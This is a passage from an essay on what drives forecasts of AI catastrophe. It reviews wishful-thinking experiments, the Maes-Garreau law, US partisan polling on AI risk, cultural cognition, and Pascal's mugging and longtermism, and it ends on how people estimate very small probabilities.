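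Both groups underestimated AI progress. For example, they predicted when an AI system would first win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. The experts said 2030 and the superforecasters said 2035, but systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

Short-run accuracy gives little reason to prefer either group's long-run forecast, since the groups were about equally accurate overall but differed eightfold on extinction. The underestimates do count against the assumption that AI will develop slowly. They count less against the sceptics' low estimates of catastrophic risk, because the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration already expected very capable AI by 2100 but doubted that it would want to kill everyone or be able to.

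### Where values could still be at work

The two sides in these studies may also have had different values from the start. In the 2022 tournament, 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The movement tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members are longtermists. The institute also recruited many of its concerned participants through this community. People who care about the distant future may be more likely to take up AI safety, where they may learn facts that raise their forecasts. Their values may also influence their forecasts directly. Comparing the two groups' medians cannot separate these possibilities.

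A list of stated reasons cannot settle whether experts disagree over values or over facts, because people do not always know why they believe what they do. Koçak and colleagues say that they analysed the reasoning people expressed, which may differ from the private reasoning behind an opinion. Rosenberg and colleagues say that their results leave open how much of the disagreement comes from arguments, from worldviews that people find hard to put into words, or from motives unrelated to the evidence.

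A worldview can also include value judgments that look like views about evidence. Suppose one person refuses to raise their forecast until an AI system has done something dangerous, while another would raise theirs on the basis of a plausible argument. The first might have found that theoretical arguments are usually wrong, which is a factual reason. Or they might think a false alarm would be especially harmful because it would delay useful technology. That is a reason to hesitate over a ban, but not to lower a forecast.

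The sceptics' remarks about policy suggest that many of them could distinguish moral premises from forecasts. One said, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Another thought that governments should respond to a 1% chance that 60% of humanity would die in the same way as to a 25% chance. This person's forecast could be twenty-five times lower than the concerned group's, and they could still support the same laws.

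A and B could also both put the risk at 10% and still disagree about a pause. Neither study examined such disagreements closely. The institute's project was about probabilities, and the podcast guests' conclusions about existential risk were mostly about how large the danger is and whether people can control it. Values would probably account for more of the conflicts in a debate about whether to stop building more capable AI. Dalio concluded in part that governments must treat job losses as an emergency, and half of his root conflicts with Altman were about values.

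## Do people forecast the AI future they want?

Experts can give factual reasons for a forecast and still be influenced by their hopes or fears, perhaps without noticing. Psychologists call one such influence *desirability bias*, the tendency to judge an outcome more likely because one wants it.

Suppose the evidence supports a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe, but a forecaster believes the chance is 5%. If her wish for humanity to survive has lowered her estimate, she has a desirability bias. But she may instead be optimistic about risks in general, or have read too little about how AI systems fail. Krizan and Windschitl give a similar example in *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism*, where people underestimate their risk of a disease because they don't know what makes people vulnerable to it. That kind of error would remain even if the forecaster didn't care about the outcome.

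Fear can push an estimate the other way. Someone might believe 20% because they are bracing for bad news, or because underestimating a danger seems worse to them than overestimating it. In *strategic reporting*, a forecaster deliberately publishes a number that differs from their credence. An executive who believes 10% might say 5% to reassure customers, and a campaigner who also believes 10% might say 20% to get a law passed.

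### Card draws and football seasons

The classic experiments use cards, because the experimenter can tell everyone the true probability. In 1951 the psychologist Marks offered children packs with a known share of picture cards. Drawing a picture card won a point with some packs and lost a point with others. When only one card in ten was a picture, almost half of the children expected to draw one if it won a point, and none did if it lost a point. Irwin repeated the experiment with undergraduates in 1953 and found a much smaller effect. Across all packs, 61% expected the card when it won points and 48% when it lost them.

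Another psychologist, Rotter, objected that participants had no reason to distinguish what they expected from what they hoped, since they lost nothing by being wrong. Later experimenters paid for accurate predictions, and the effect mostly persisted.

In 2007 Krizan and Windschitl pooled the experiments that had manipulated what people wanted. When participants had to predict the outcome of a game of chance, wanting an outcome multiplied the odds of predicting it by 2.26, enough to raise a 50% rate of prediction to about 69%. When they gave a probability or rated their confidence, the average effect was almost exactly zero. For more natural events, such as dart contests, desire had a small effect on probabilities (0.2 standard deviations), but that average came from only five experiments with very different results. Krizan and Windschitl called the evidence that desires influence expectations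 "surprisingly thin".

One of the five, their own, found that people can be pessimistic about an outcome they want. Students stood to earn more if a teammate won a trivia contest. They were too optimistic about the teammate's chances in easy categories, such as fast food chains, and too pessimistic in hard ones, such as baroque music, even though the hard categories were presumably just as hard for the opponent. Someone who dwells on how difficult it would be to control a superintelligence might similarly overlook how difficult a takeover would be for the AI.

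Small prizes may be too weak to show the effect of strong wishes on forecasts. Massey, Simmons and Armor (2011), in *Hope Over Experience*, therefore studied fans of American football, who already cared a great deal about the games. Before each week of the 2008 season, the fans predicted the winner and margin of every game. Accurate predictions earned money, and a website showed everyone's results. The main analysis covered the 386 fans who completed at least 14 of the 17 weekly surveys.

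Every week, fans predicted a win for their favourite team at least 60% of the time, but those teams won exactly half of their games. The fans became better at telling which games their team would win, but they were as over-optimistic after four months as after four weeks.

Massey and colleagues controlled for the strength of the teams and for how well fans knew them, and the bias remained. It extended to teams that a fan merely liked. It was also larger in weeks when a fan wanted the win more, which a lifelong attachment can't explain. However, fans rated their desire after making their predictions, so a confident prediction might have strengthened their desire. The bias was greatest in close games. When the bookmakers' figures implied a 50% chance of winning, fans picked their favourite team to win about 70% of the time.

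Some fans might have predicted a win out of loyalty without believing it. To test this, Simmons and Massey, in *Is optimism real?*, promised people either $5 or $50 for correctly predicting the winner of a single game. Even with $50 at stake, a team's fans were much more likely than neutral people to predict that it would win. This suggests that most of the optimism was sincere, though $50 may not have been enough to overcome loyalty. Lower optimism at $50 than at $5 would have been ambiguous too, because fans may bet against their own team to get some money if it loses.

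### Predictions and probabilities

People seem to show more wishful thinking when asked "who will win?" than when asked "who is more likely to win?", even though a consistent person would give the same answer to both. In *People Express More Bias in Their Predictions than in Their Likelihood Judgments*, Park, Windschitl and colleagues showed 269 students about six minutes of a close college basketball game. A coin flip gave each student a team, and the student would get a candy bar if that team won. The video stopped with ten seconds left and one team ahead by a point. Among students who had to predict the winner, 75.4% chose their own team, compared with 48.9% of those who had to say which team was more likely to win.

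Both questions offered only two answers, so the difference didn't come from giving some students a finer scale. The result held in later experiments with an endurance race. Park and colleagues think people treat a prediction as partly a hunch. They also cite research in which many petroleum experts showed the same split, predicting that a well would succeed after giving it less than a 30% chance.

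Windschitl, Smith and colleagues (2010) proposed in *The desirability bias in predictions* that people often assess evidence realistically but guess the answer they prefer when the choice feels arbitrary. To test this, they asked trivia questions, such as whether a whale or a lion makes the louder noise, and paid participants if a particular answer was true. The payments affected predictions only on questions so hard that participants saw no reason to favour either answer.

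In *The Desirability Bias in Predictions under Aleatory and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Windschitl, Miller and colleagues report six studies in which evenly balanced evidence also increased the bias. In some of them, students inspected two toy cars and then predicted which would win a race. Wanting a car to win affected their predictions more when the two cars looked equally fast. Adding bumps and posts to the course to make the races more random did not reliably increase the bias.

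### How AI forecasts compare

AI forecasts meet several of the conditions in which desirability bias is strongest. People care far more about whether humanity survives than about winning a small prize such as a candy bar, and the evidence is ambiguous enough for informed people to interpret it in opposite ways. This ambiguity differs somewhat from that of a close football game, where the odds are nearly even, because a person may be unsure whether the risk from AI is 1% or 5%.

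AI forecasters get little feedback, and even football fans, who saw new results every week, stayed biased. Krizan and Windschitl suggest that people do less wishful thinking when they expect events to prove them right or wrong. That expectation could make forecasts about next year's AI systems less wishful, but probably not forecasts about extinction by 2100.

We should expect more wishful thinking in a prediction, such as "AI won't kill us", than in the same person's p(doom), which is a likelihood judgment. Wishful thinking had a near-zero effect on probabilities in the card experiments, but that is only weak evidence that it doesn't affect p(doom), because participants could get the right probability from the deck and nobody can do that for AI.

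Some AI forecasters can also influence the outcome. Krizan and Windschitl left outcomes that people can influence out of their review, because a runner who wants to win will train harder and may reasonably expect to do better. The head of an AI company who wants safe systems has a similar reason to be slightly more optimistic, but a student with the same wish doesn't.

A simple desirability bias cannot explain why experts disagree so much about catastrophe. Nearly everyone wants humanity to survive, so the bias should lower nearly everyone's p(doom). Yet the concerned group in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration dreaded catastrophe and still gave it a far higher probability than the sceptics did. If motives influenced these forecasts, they must have included something besides the wish to survive, perhaps fear, the wish to be right, or the wish to have one's work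 matter.

### Timelines and life expectancy

The best-known charge of wishful thinking about AI is the *Maes-Garreau law*, which Kevin Kelly of *Wired* magazine formulated in 2007. It holds that people tend to predict that exciting technologies will arrive in the last years of their own lives, in time to save them from death. According to AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law*, the idea came from Pattie Maes, who found that public predictions of when people would be able to upload their minds to computers matched the years in which the predictors would turn seventy, though nobody kept the data.

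In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Armstrong and Sotala used AI predictions made since 1950 to test the Maes-Garreau law, which holds that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives. They could estimate the predictor's date of death for 55 predictions of human-level AI, and only 12 of those predictions (22%) fell within five years of it. AI Impacts used a later version of the data and found a correlation of −0.017 between a person's age and the number of years they expected to wait for AI. If people chose dates to fit their own lifespans, older people should have predicted much shorter waits.

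These results count against the law, but they test only one form of wishful thinking. A 30-year-old who hopes that AI will cure ageing has no reason to prefer that it arrive when they are 80 rather than 50. A wishful forecast could therefore fall decades before the forecaster's death and look impartial. Forecasters also want different things, so if enthusiasts made their dates earlier and worried people made theirs later, the two biases could cancel out in the average. AI Impacts adds that human-level AI would not directly save anyone from death, so the law might still hold for predictions about uploading.

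Armstrong and Sotala also considered whether researchers choose their forecasts strategically. A researcher who always puts AI 15 to 25 years away can claim to be doing important work with little risk of being proved wrong before retirement. Of 62 expert predictions, 21 put AI between 16 and 25 years away, which they regarded as weak evidence that experts prefer such dates. They reported a similar pattern among non-experts, who have less of a career to protect. But Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that a spreadsheet error had led them to conclude that the two groups were indistinguishable, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The comparison therefore can't show whether career worries influenced the forecasts. Someone who sincerely believed AI was twenty years away would also make the same forecast.

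### Insiders and outsiders

Leaders and staff of AI companies are obvious people to suspect of wishful forecasting, since many of them would gain money and status from rapid progress. In a parallel case from sports, a study reported by HealthDay (2015) found that 32 ESPN journalists, each assigned to a single football team, were too optimistic about how many games their teams would win. A reporter who follows one team might notice its improvements and overlook its rivals', even without caring who wins. Someone who watches an AI system improve every week may likewise give too little thought to obstacles outside the laboratory.

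However, insiders see unpublished results. If a company's engineers expect human-level AI earlier than academics do, their forecasts may reflect wishful thinking, better information or both. They may also have joined the company because they already expected human-level AI to arrive soon.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel called LEAP, which includes AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and people with strong forecasting records. In LEAP's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026), the median expert expected AGI in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, assuming it arrives before 2100. Working on AI evidently doesn't always go with expecting AGI sooner. But the expert median combines company insiders with academics and policy researchers, so we can't tell from it whether the insiders are more optimistic than the rest.

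AI Impacts suggested another test, which is whether people who expect human-level AI to be good for society also expect it soon. Some surveys have collected suitable data. Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers about timelines and long-run effects, and LEAP asked its panel about timelines and AI's overall impact on the United States over the next 20 years. However, a person who expects AI to bring large benefits for society might still not want it, because they hate the thought of losing their profession.

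None of this evidence directly tests whether wanting an AI outcome makes people think it more likely.

### Which came first, the wish or the forecast?

Before the US presidential election of 1932, 93% of Franklin Roosevelt's supporters predicted that he would win, and 73% of Herbert Hoover's supporters predicted that Hoover would. Krizan and Windschitl (2009) argue in *Wishful Thinking about the Future* that such correlations between preference and prediction are not enough to establish wishful thinking. Some voters may have come to support a candidate because they expected him to win. Others may have known something about a candidate that made them both like him and expect him to do well.

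Reverse causation is probably a bigger problem for AI than for elections. A person who becomes convinced that AI will kill everyone has good reason to dislike AI progress, even if they favored it before.

In this invented example, forecasts affect wishes and wishes have no effect on forecasts. A hundred people study the evidence and conclude that the risk of catastrophe is 2%, and another hundred conclude that it is 20%. Each person then decides whether to welcome faster progress:

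| | Risk of 2% | Risk of 20% | Average forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welcome faster progress | 80 people | 30 people | 7% |
| Oppose faster progress | 20 people | 70 people | 16% |

Among these 200 people, opponents of faster progress estimate more than twice the risk that supporters do. None of them based their estimate on what they wanted to be true, but a survey would still find a strong link between wanting AI and thinking it safe, and a critic could wrongly accuse either side of believing what suits it.

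Mistaken forecasts don't show whether people predict the future they want, either. If AI arrived ten years later than enthusiasts predicted, they might simply have relied on a bad model of how quickly research advances.

### An experiment that could separate them

Researchers can avoid reverse causation by randomly assigning what people want, as Park and colleagues did with a coin flip. They can't randomly assign the wish for human survival, but they could run a similar experiment with smaller AI events. Suppose a difficult new test for AI systems has just come out, and the evidence suggests about a 50% chance that at least one system will pass it within six months. Everyone in the experiment reads the same information. A randomly chosen third will win $100 if a system passes in that time, another third will win $100 if none does, and the rest will win nothing either way.

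The participants then state a probability. They earn a separate reward for accuracy, set by a proper scoring rule, under which forecasters expect the best score when they report their true credence. If those who gain from a pass average 56% and those who gain from a failure average 48%, desire has probably caused the difference, because the stakes were assigned at random. The group with no stake would help to measure general optimism, since researchers could compare its average forecast over many such questions with how often the events happened.

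The two payments could interfere with each other. A participant who wins $100 if a system passes might report a low probability as insurance, to earn the accuracy reward if no system passes. The researchers could prevent this by paying each person either the prize or the accuracy reward, chosen by lot at the end. They should also leave out anyone who works on the systems and could affect the result.

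A second experiment could measure how much beliefs influence wishes. Researchers would randomly assign people to receive an accurate briefing on either evidence of danger or evidence of safety, then ask them some weeks later how much they want AI to advance.

The main weakness of the first experiment is that $100 matters much less than the future of humanity, so a null result wouldn't show that stronger wishes have no effect on forecasts. Following the same people for several years would help, because if their enthusiasm for AI usually changed before their forecasts did, that would be evidence of desirability bias, though a frightening news story could still change both.

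### Inferring wishes from forecasts

Accusations of wishful thinking about AI are probably more common than the evidence justifies. One reason is that people treat a forecast as a clue to what the forecaster wants. Stavrova's *Social Perception of Forecasters* reports three experiments in which observers believed that someone who thought an outcome likely wanted it more than someone who thought it unlikely. In examples from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, people assumed that someone who forecast a snowy winter wanted more snow, and that someone who forecast the legalisation of same-sex marriage supported it.

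The inference from what people forecast to what they want was more common for outcomes that people do tend to think likelier when they want them. Few people would conclude that a researcher with a p(doom) of 50% wants everyone to die, but they might well conclude that the researcher dislikes technology or wants strict regulation. They might also conclude that someone with a p(doom) of 1% sides with the AI companies.

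Stavrova also found that when a forecast did not fit the forecaster's stated preferences, observers doubted that the forecaster really held them. An AI safety researcher who thinks catastrophe very unlikely could therefore lose the trust of colleagues who share her values. That risk gives her a motive to report a higher probability than she believes, or to keep quiet.

Forecasters also have a motive to adjust their numbers to seem more credible. Marginal Revolution's *Observers expect forecasters to show high confidence* (2015) describes research by Bagchi and Ince in which people judged a forecaster who gave a team a 70% chance of winning to be more confident and trustworthy than one who gave it 30%. They also assumed that the first had done more thorough analysis. A forecaster who wants people to take an AI risk seriously might therefore exaggerate it. But one who believes the risk is 10%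 can sound authoritative without lying by giving a 90% chance that humanity will avoid the harm.

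## Do politics and ideology predict estimates of AI catastrophe?

People might guess that someone with a p(doom) of 50% is on the political left, since the left tends to favour regulating business. Polls could test this guess, but few ask for a probability of catastrophe. Most ask how worried people are about AI in general, whether they like AI companies, or whether they want more regulation.

One person can give very different answers to these questions. A voter might put the chance of extinction at 1%, worry about AI because of her job, like the company whose chatbot she uses, and oppose regulation because she distrusts the government.

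Even a question about extinction may not measure a forecast. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. People can have good reason to be concerned about even a small chance of extinction, so the 73% reflects both forecasts and values.

A poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026 came closer to measuring forecasts. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that 27% said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Some of the 27% may expect extinction only in the distant future. Others may not have meant "likely" very seriously, which is a reason not to treat poll answers as carefully considered probability estimates.

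### Cultural cognition

*Cultural cognition*, a theory associated with the Yale law professor Dan Kahan, holds that people tend to accept claims about risk that fit the values of their group. A voter who disagrees with their group about climate change can lose friends over it, even though one voter's opinion has almost no effect on the climate.

Kahan places people on two scales, from hierarchical to egalitarian and from individualist to communitarian. Individualists value free markets, so they tend to play down environmental dangers that would justify restrictions on business. Egalitarians more readily believe in dangers they can blame on powerful industries. His theory also predicts that people who reason well will be more divided, because they are better at defending their group's position. Kahan and his colleagues reported this pattern for climate change in 2012.

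The theory seems to predict that individualists will consider an AI catastrophe less likely than egalitarians will. In the United States, that would roughly mean lower estimates from Republicans than from Democrats. But a religious conservative might see superintelligence as an attempt to play God, and a progressive might dismiss talk of extinction as advertising by technology companies. The theory makes a clear prediction only once people associate a risk with one political side. If a poll finds no difference between the parties, a defender of the theory can reply that people don't yet associate AI risk with either side.

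### American polls since 2023

In spring 2023, a Reuters/Ipsos poll asked Americans whether AI threatens humanity. According to Business Insider, 61% said it does, including 70% of those who voted for Donald Trump in 2020 and 60% of those who voted for Joe Biden. Evangelical Christians were also more likely than other Christians to agree strongly. A simple reading of cultural cognition theory predicts the opposite, that Trump voters would be less worried than Biden voters.

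The gap soon closed on a more general question. The Pew Research Center regularly asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports that 59% of Republicans and 46% of Democrats were more concerned in 2023. In Pew's June 2025 survey of 5,023 adults, the figures were 50% and 51%. Because Pew repeated its question, this is better evidence of change than a comparison between different polls.

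Two studies from October 2025 also found little difference between Democrats and Republicans. *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) asked 2,519 adults how risky AI will be for society. Among Democrats, 48.7% chose one of the two highest ratings, compared with 47.0% of Republicans. Responses differed more by age than by party, with 57.4% of people aged 18 to 25 choosing those ratings, compared with 44.1% of people aged 65 or over.

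The other study, which Travis M. describes in *What's scaring people about AI?*, measured ideology directly. It surveyed 403 Americans, who rated their concern about 16 possible harms. How conservative or progressive they were had no significant effect on their average concern. But conservatives were slightly less worried about inequality and discrimination, as Kahan's theory would predict for harms that matter especially to egalitarians.

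The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked about AI's impact on the United States over the next ten years. In February and March 2026, it surveyed 1,330 adults, and 45% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans expected a negative impact. In June and July, it surveyed 1,320 adults, most of them the same people, and the figures were 41% and 36%. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also gives the shares who expected a negative impact in particular areas:

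| Area | Democrats | Republicans | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical research | 17% | 13% | 4 points |
| Privacy and data security | 74% | 65% | 9 points |
| The economy | 45% | 30% | 15 points |
| Employment and jobs | 66% | 50% | 16 points |
| The environment | 58% | 37% | 21 points |

The widest gap is over the environment, which divided the parties long before chatbots existed, so people may be fitting AI into arguments they already had. Human extinction is not among these areas, though, and a person's views on data centres and water supplies are weak evidence of whether they expect AI systems to kill everyone.

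Borwein, Magistro, Alvarez and colleagues looked for this kind of existing division in *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* (*Public Opinion Quarterly*, 2026). They asked 6,056 Americans and Canadians how AI would affect prices, product quality, wages and jobs, then grouped them statistically by their pattern of answers. One large group expected AI to harm consumers and replace workers, and preferred policies that delay job losses over those that help workers adapt. The groups divided along existing party lines. The survey dates from November 2023, according to Caltech, so these divisions existed before most politicians had said much about AI. But the questions concerned the economy, and someone could expect mass unemployment while dismissing the idea that AI could cause extinction.

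### Companies, regulation and catastrophe

Views of AI companies have diverged by party much more than general concern about AI has. In the 2026 Axios Harris poll, which rates the reputations of well-known companies, OpenAI scored 12 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats. Axios (2026) reports that the gap was one point in 2024. Anthropic's gap was still only one point after it angered the Trump administration by refusing to lift safeguards against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The two companies build similar technology, so the difference in their partisan gaps probably reflects politics more than forecasts of what AI will do.

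Answers to questions about regulation also depend on who is in power. In March 2025, two months after Trump returned to office, Pew found that 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, while about a third of Republicans and 54% of Democrats trusted the European Union to do so. In summer 2026, 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans told the Annenberg researchers that the government had done too little to regulate AI. Some of those Democrats may have been expressing their opinion of the president.

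A POLITICO poll of 2,064 adults, which the firm Public First conducted on 13–15 September 2026, asked about both the risk and the policy. Respondents rated the risk that AI will destroy humanity in words, not percentages. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), the results by 2024 vote were:

| | Harris voters | Trump voters |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain to destroy humanity | 17% | 17% |
| Significant risk | 26% | 17% |
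| Moderate risk | 29% | 27% |
| At least moderate risk (total) | 72% | 61% |
| Pause AI development | 58% | 44% |
| Continue AI development | 28% | 40% |

Of these polls, this one comes closest to showing whether politics predicts p(doom), and it shows a modest link. Most people in both voting groups see at least a moderate risk, so knowing how someone voted wouldn't change your best guess about whether they do. Respondents with the same forecast could also describe the risk differently, since whether a risk counts as "significant" depends partly on the stakes.

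The difference in perceived risk probably explains only part of the difference in support for a pause. Suppose that people who see at least a moderate risk are 40 percentage points more likely to support a pause than people who don't, whichever candidate they voted for. The 11-point difference in perceived risk would then account for 0.4 × 11 = 4.4 points of the 14-point difference in support. The 40-point figure is made up and the poll has a margin of error, but the remaining gap could easily come from values, such as how much people care about economic growth, or from forecasts the poll didn't cover, such as whether China would pause too.

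### Have politicians begun to divide the public?

Many voters learn their side's position from politicians. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, a progressive, proposed a ban on developing superintelligence, while Trump opposed slowing down. Cumhuriyet's *ABD'liler yapay zekanın günün birinde insanlığı yok edebileceğini düşünüyor* reports that Trump also called the idea of AI getting out of control a conspiracy. If voters follow these leaders, Democrats should become more worried about catastrophe and Republicans less.

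Some evidence fits this. Trump voters were ten points more likely than Biden voters to see a threat to humanity in 2023, and Harris voters were about ten points more likely than Trump voters to see at least a moderate risk in 2026. But the two polls used different questions. Pew kept its question the same, and the gap between the parties in its data had already closed by June 2025, so the statements of 2026 can't have closed it. The change of president may have contributed. The share of Democrats who were more concerned than excited had also been rising since 2021, so they may simply have become more worried as they learned more about AI.

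In the Annenberg surveys, Democrats and Republicans did not move further apart on AI in the first half of 2026. Between the two waves, the party gap shrank from 7 points to 5 on whether AI's impact will be negative, and from 24 to 22 on whether the government has done too little. These changes are well within the margin of error. Opposition to new local data centres rose in both parties, from 57% to 69% among Democrats and from 39% to 54% among Republicans.

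However, the second wave ended on 19 July, before the arguments of September. Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports on a later poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, in which about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. Most people in both parties wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control. Many Republicans evidently disagree with Trump about the pace of AI, and in the POLITICO poll slightly more of his voters wanted a pause than wanted development to continue.

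One reason may be that politicians have not divided neatly by party. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* reports that Sanders headlined a Washington event on the dangers of AI in September 2026 alongside Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser on the far right. Tech Brew (2025) describes a conflict among Republicans between populists and supporters of Silicon Valley, and adds that 99 senators voted down a moratorium on state AI laws in 2025. Republicans will hear opposite things about AI depending on whether they take cues from Bannon or Trump.

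Voters may still see the parties as less distinct on AI than on other subjects. In early 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Kamala Harris would have done a better job than Trump in eight policy areas. For AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said she would have. That 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight, according to the center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026). It is still far larger than any gap in what Democrats and Republicans expect AI to do.

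None of these polls can show that a politician's statement changed anyone's forecast. To test that, researchers could show people the same warning about AI, tell a randomly chosen half that it came from Sanders and the rest that it came from Bannon, and then ask for a probability of catastrophe. Both men have warned about AI, so they could probably find a statement that each would endorse. If Democrats gave higher probabilities when told the warning came from Sanders, and Republicans when told it came from Bannon, political loyalty would have affected their forecasts.

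### Other countries and experts

There is much less evidence from outside the United States. *Causal Beliefs about the Economic Effects of AI among Politicians and the Public* compares 1,100 local politicians in Canada with 5,510 of their constituents and finds that the two groups have systematically different beliefs about how AI will affect firms, consumers and workers. Like the study by Borwein and colleagues, it concerns the economy. Whether left-wing and right-wing voters in Europe or Asia differ over AI catastrophe is an open question, and the American pattern may not hold in countries with different parties and AI industries.

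No published dataset appears to link individual researchers' or forecasters' politics to their estimates of AI catastrophe. The nearest thing is the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, in which the experts had closer ties to effective altruism than the superforecasters did and gave higher estimates of extinction risk. It would be more informative to test whether, among experts in the same field who have read the same research, those who care more about future generations give higher estimates.

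Public polls are a poor substitute for data on AI researchers, who know far more about AI than most voters. Kahan's theory implies that this knowledge could make political differences larger. Only 10 people in the survey that Travis M. describes called themselves experts, which is too few to test the idea.

Polls don't usually measure the moral premises that matter most here, either. Eom and colleagues' survey is a partial exception, since they asked about morality separately from risk. About 27% of their respondents agreed that it is wrong to create AI whatever its potential benefits, and 36% agreed that it would be irresponsible *not* to create it. Their report doesn't show whether the first group also thought AI was riskier. Party is only a rough guide to these premises, because two Republicans can disagree about how much risk is acceptable or how much future generations count.

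### What a partisan gap would show

Suppose a good poll found that Democrats put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 15% on average and Republicans put it at 5%. The gap would be a reason to suspect that something other than the evidence had affected at least one party's answers. But Democrats and Republicans work in different jobs and follow different news, so they might have seen different evidence.

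The gap also wouldn't show which party was closer to the truth. It would be the same size whether the evidence supported 15%, making Republicans too optimistic, or 5%, making Democrats too pessimistic. Americans are divided by party over whether human activity is warming the planet, even though the temperature records support one side.

Democrats and Republicans could make the same forecasts and still both be wrong or biased. Both have seen the same films, and some people think of those films when asked about AI. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, mentioned *The Terminator* when the Associated Press interviewed him on the subject. If a film about killer robots raised everyone's estimate by ten points, comparing the two parties would not reveal it.

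## Do longtermist stakes inflate small probabilities of extinction?

Critics of longtermism often suspect that it leads people to overestimate the chance of extinction. This suspicion combines three claims. The first, about decisions, is that if trillions of future lives are at stake, even a tiny probability justifies action, so nobody needs to check it. This could be true even if every forecast were accurate. The second, about psychology, is that people won't give a probability low enough to defeat the case for action. The third, about incentives, is that a community that gains attention and money from high estimates will produce them.

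### Pascal's mugging

Blaise Pascal argued that it is rational to believe in God even if God probably doesn't exist, because the possible reward is infinite. *Pascal's mugging*, a term the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky coined in 2007, replaces the infinite reward with an enormous finite one. In Bostrom's 2009 dialogue about it, a mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises him an astronomical reward in return. Pascal thinks the mugger is almost certainly lying. But if his credence doesn't fall as fast as the promised reward grows, the mugger can always promise enough that handing over the wallet has the highest expected utility.

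Balfour, in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, adapts the story to existential risk. A stranger in a pub asks a descendant of Pascal to buy him a pint. He claims that a secret organisation is about to release a disease that will kill everyone, and that the brewery also makes the only vaccine but needs another £2 for its electricity bill. Pascal gives the plot a credence of one in a billion. If the plot is real, he thinks there is a one in a million chance that the pint will make the difference. About 10¹⁶ people could live in the future if humanity survives, so the pint saves on average

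1/10⁹ × 1/10⁶ × 10¹⁶ = 10 lives

Pascal objects that humanity will probably die out later anyway. If the chance of that is 99%, the pint still saves a tenth of a life, or one life for every £20.

In this story, the stakes make a tiny probability decisive without leading Pascal to overestimate it. The probability still needs to be checked. If the right probability were a thousand times lower, saving a life would cost £20,000, and Pascal could do more good with malaria nets, which save a life for about $4,000 on the figures Greaves and MacAskill use. But he made up "one in a million" on the spot, and he can't tell whether it should have been one in a billion.

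The mugger then argues that every choice carries some risk of extinction. Driving to one shop might cause a crash that kills a diplomat who was about to prevent a nuclear war. Pascal replies that the other shop has bright orange packaging, which might make some future leader more impulsive. The mugger answers that the two risks are unlikely to be exactly equal, and that any difference would outweigh Pascal's ordinary reasons for choosing a shop. Pascal could avoid this conclusion without revising any forecast by giving up expected utility maximisation, or perhaps by becoming averse to risk or caring less about the distant future.

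The usual reply is that people who worry about AI don't rely on tiny probabilities. The concerned group in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration began with a median estimate of 25%. Even a 5% chance of extinction means 400 million expected deaths among the eight billion people now alive, so one can think the risk matters without considering future generations. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), prominent critics of these estimates, accept in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a 10% chance of extinction over a few decades would obviously make AI a top priority, and that even a 1% chance of a catastrophe on that scale would have drastic implications.

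Whether the case for spending on AI risk needs longtermism depends partly on the size of the risk. In Greaves and MacAskill's figures, the risk is 0.1% and $1 billion would avert 1% of it. If the catastrophe would kill everyone now alive, that spending would save 80,000 present people on average, at $12,500 each, which is more than it costs to save a life with malaria nets. With a 5% risk and the same assumptions, the cost falls to $250 each, far less than with nets. The two costs are equal at a risk of about 0.3%. Below that, the case for spending on AI rather than nets depends on future people, and probabilities this small are also the hardest to estimate.

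The argument can still involve tiny probabilities when p(doom) is high. Someone who puts the risk at 25% may have only a one in a billion chance of preventing the catastrophe by giving up a weekend to work on it. That chance would save eight present lives on average, so the weekend may be worthwhile, but the one in a billion estimate is no easier to check than Pascal's one in a million.

### Numbers below 1%

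The best evidence that people struggle with very small probabilities is the institute's public survey in which the median estimate of extinction fell from 5% to about one in 15 million when people answered in the form "1 in X". As Karger and colleagues (2023) report in *Forecasting existential risks*, the 912 college graduates who answered in percentages also gave a median of 2% for extinction caused by AI. In the follow-up with the same sample, the researchers first gave examples of events with known probabilities:

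- a coin landing tails, 1 in 2
- dying from lightning at some point in one's life, 1 in 300,000
- a random newborn becoming US president, 1 in 10 million

Respondents then filled in the X. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction caused by AI was now 1 in 30 million, and their median estimate for extinction from any cause was 750,000 times lower than before.

The researchers changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so the result doesn't show which mattered more. To find out, they could give one group the lightning example as 0.0003% and ask for a percentage, and give another group only common events, such as dice rolls, and ask for "1 in X".

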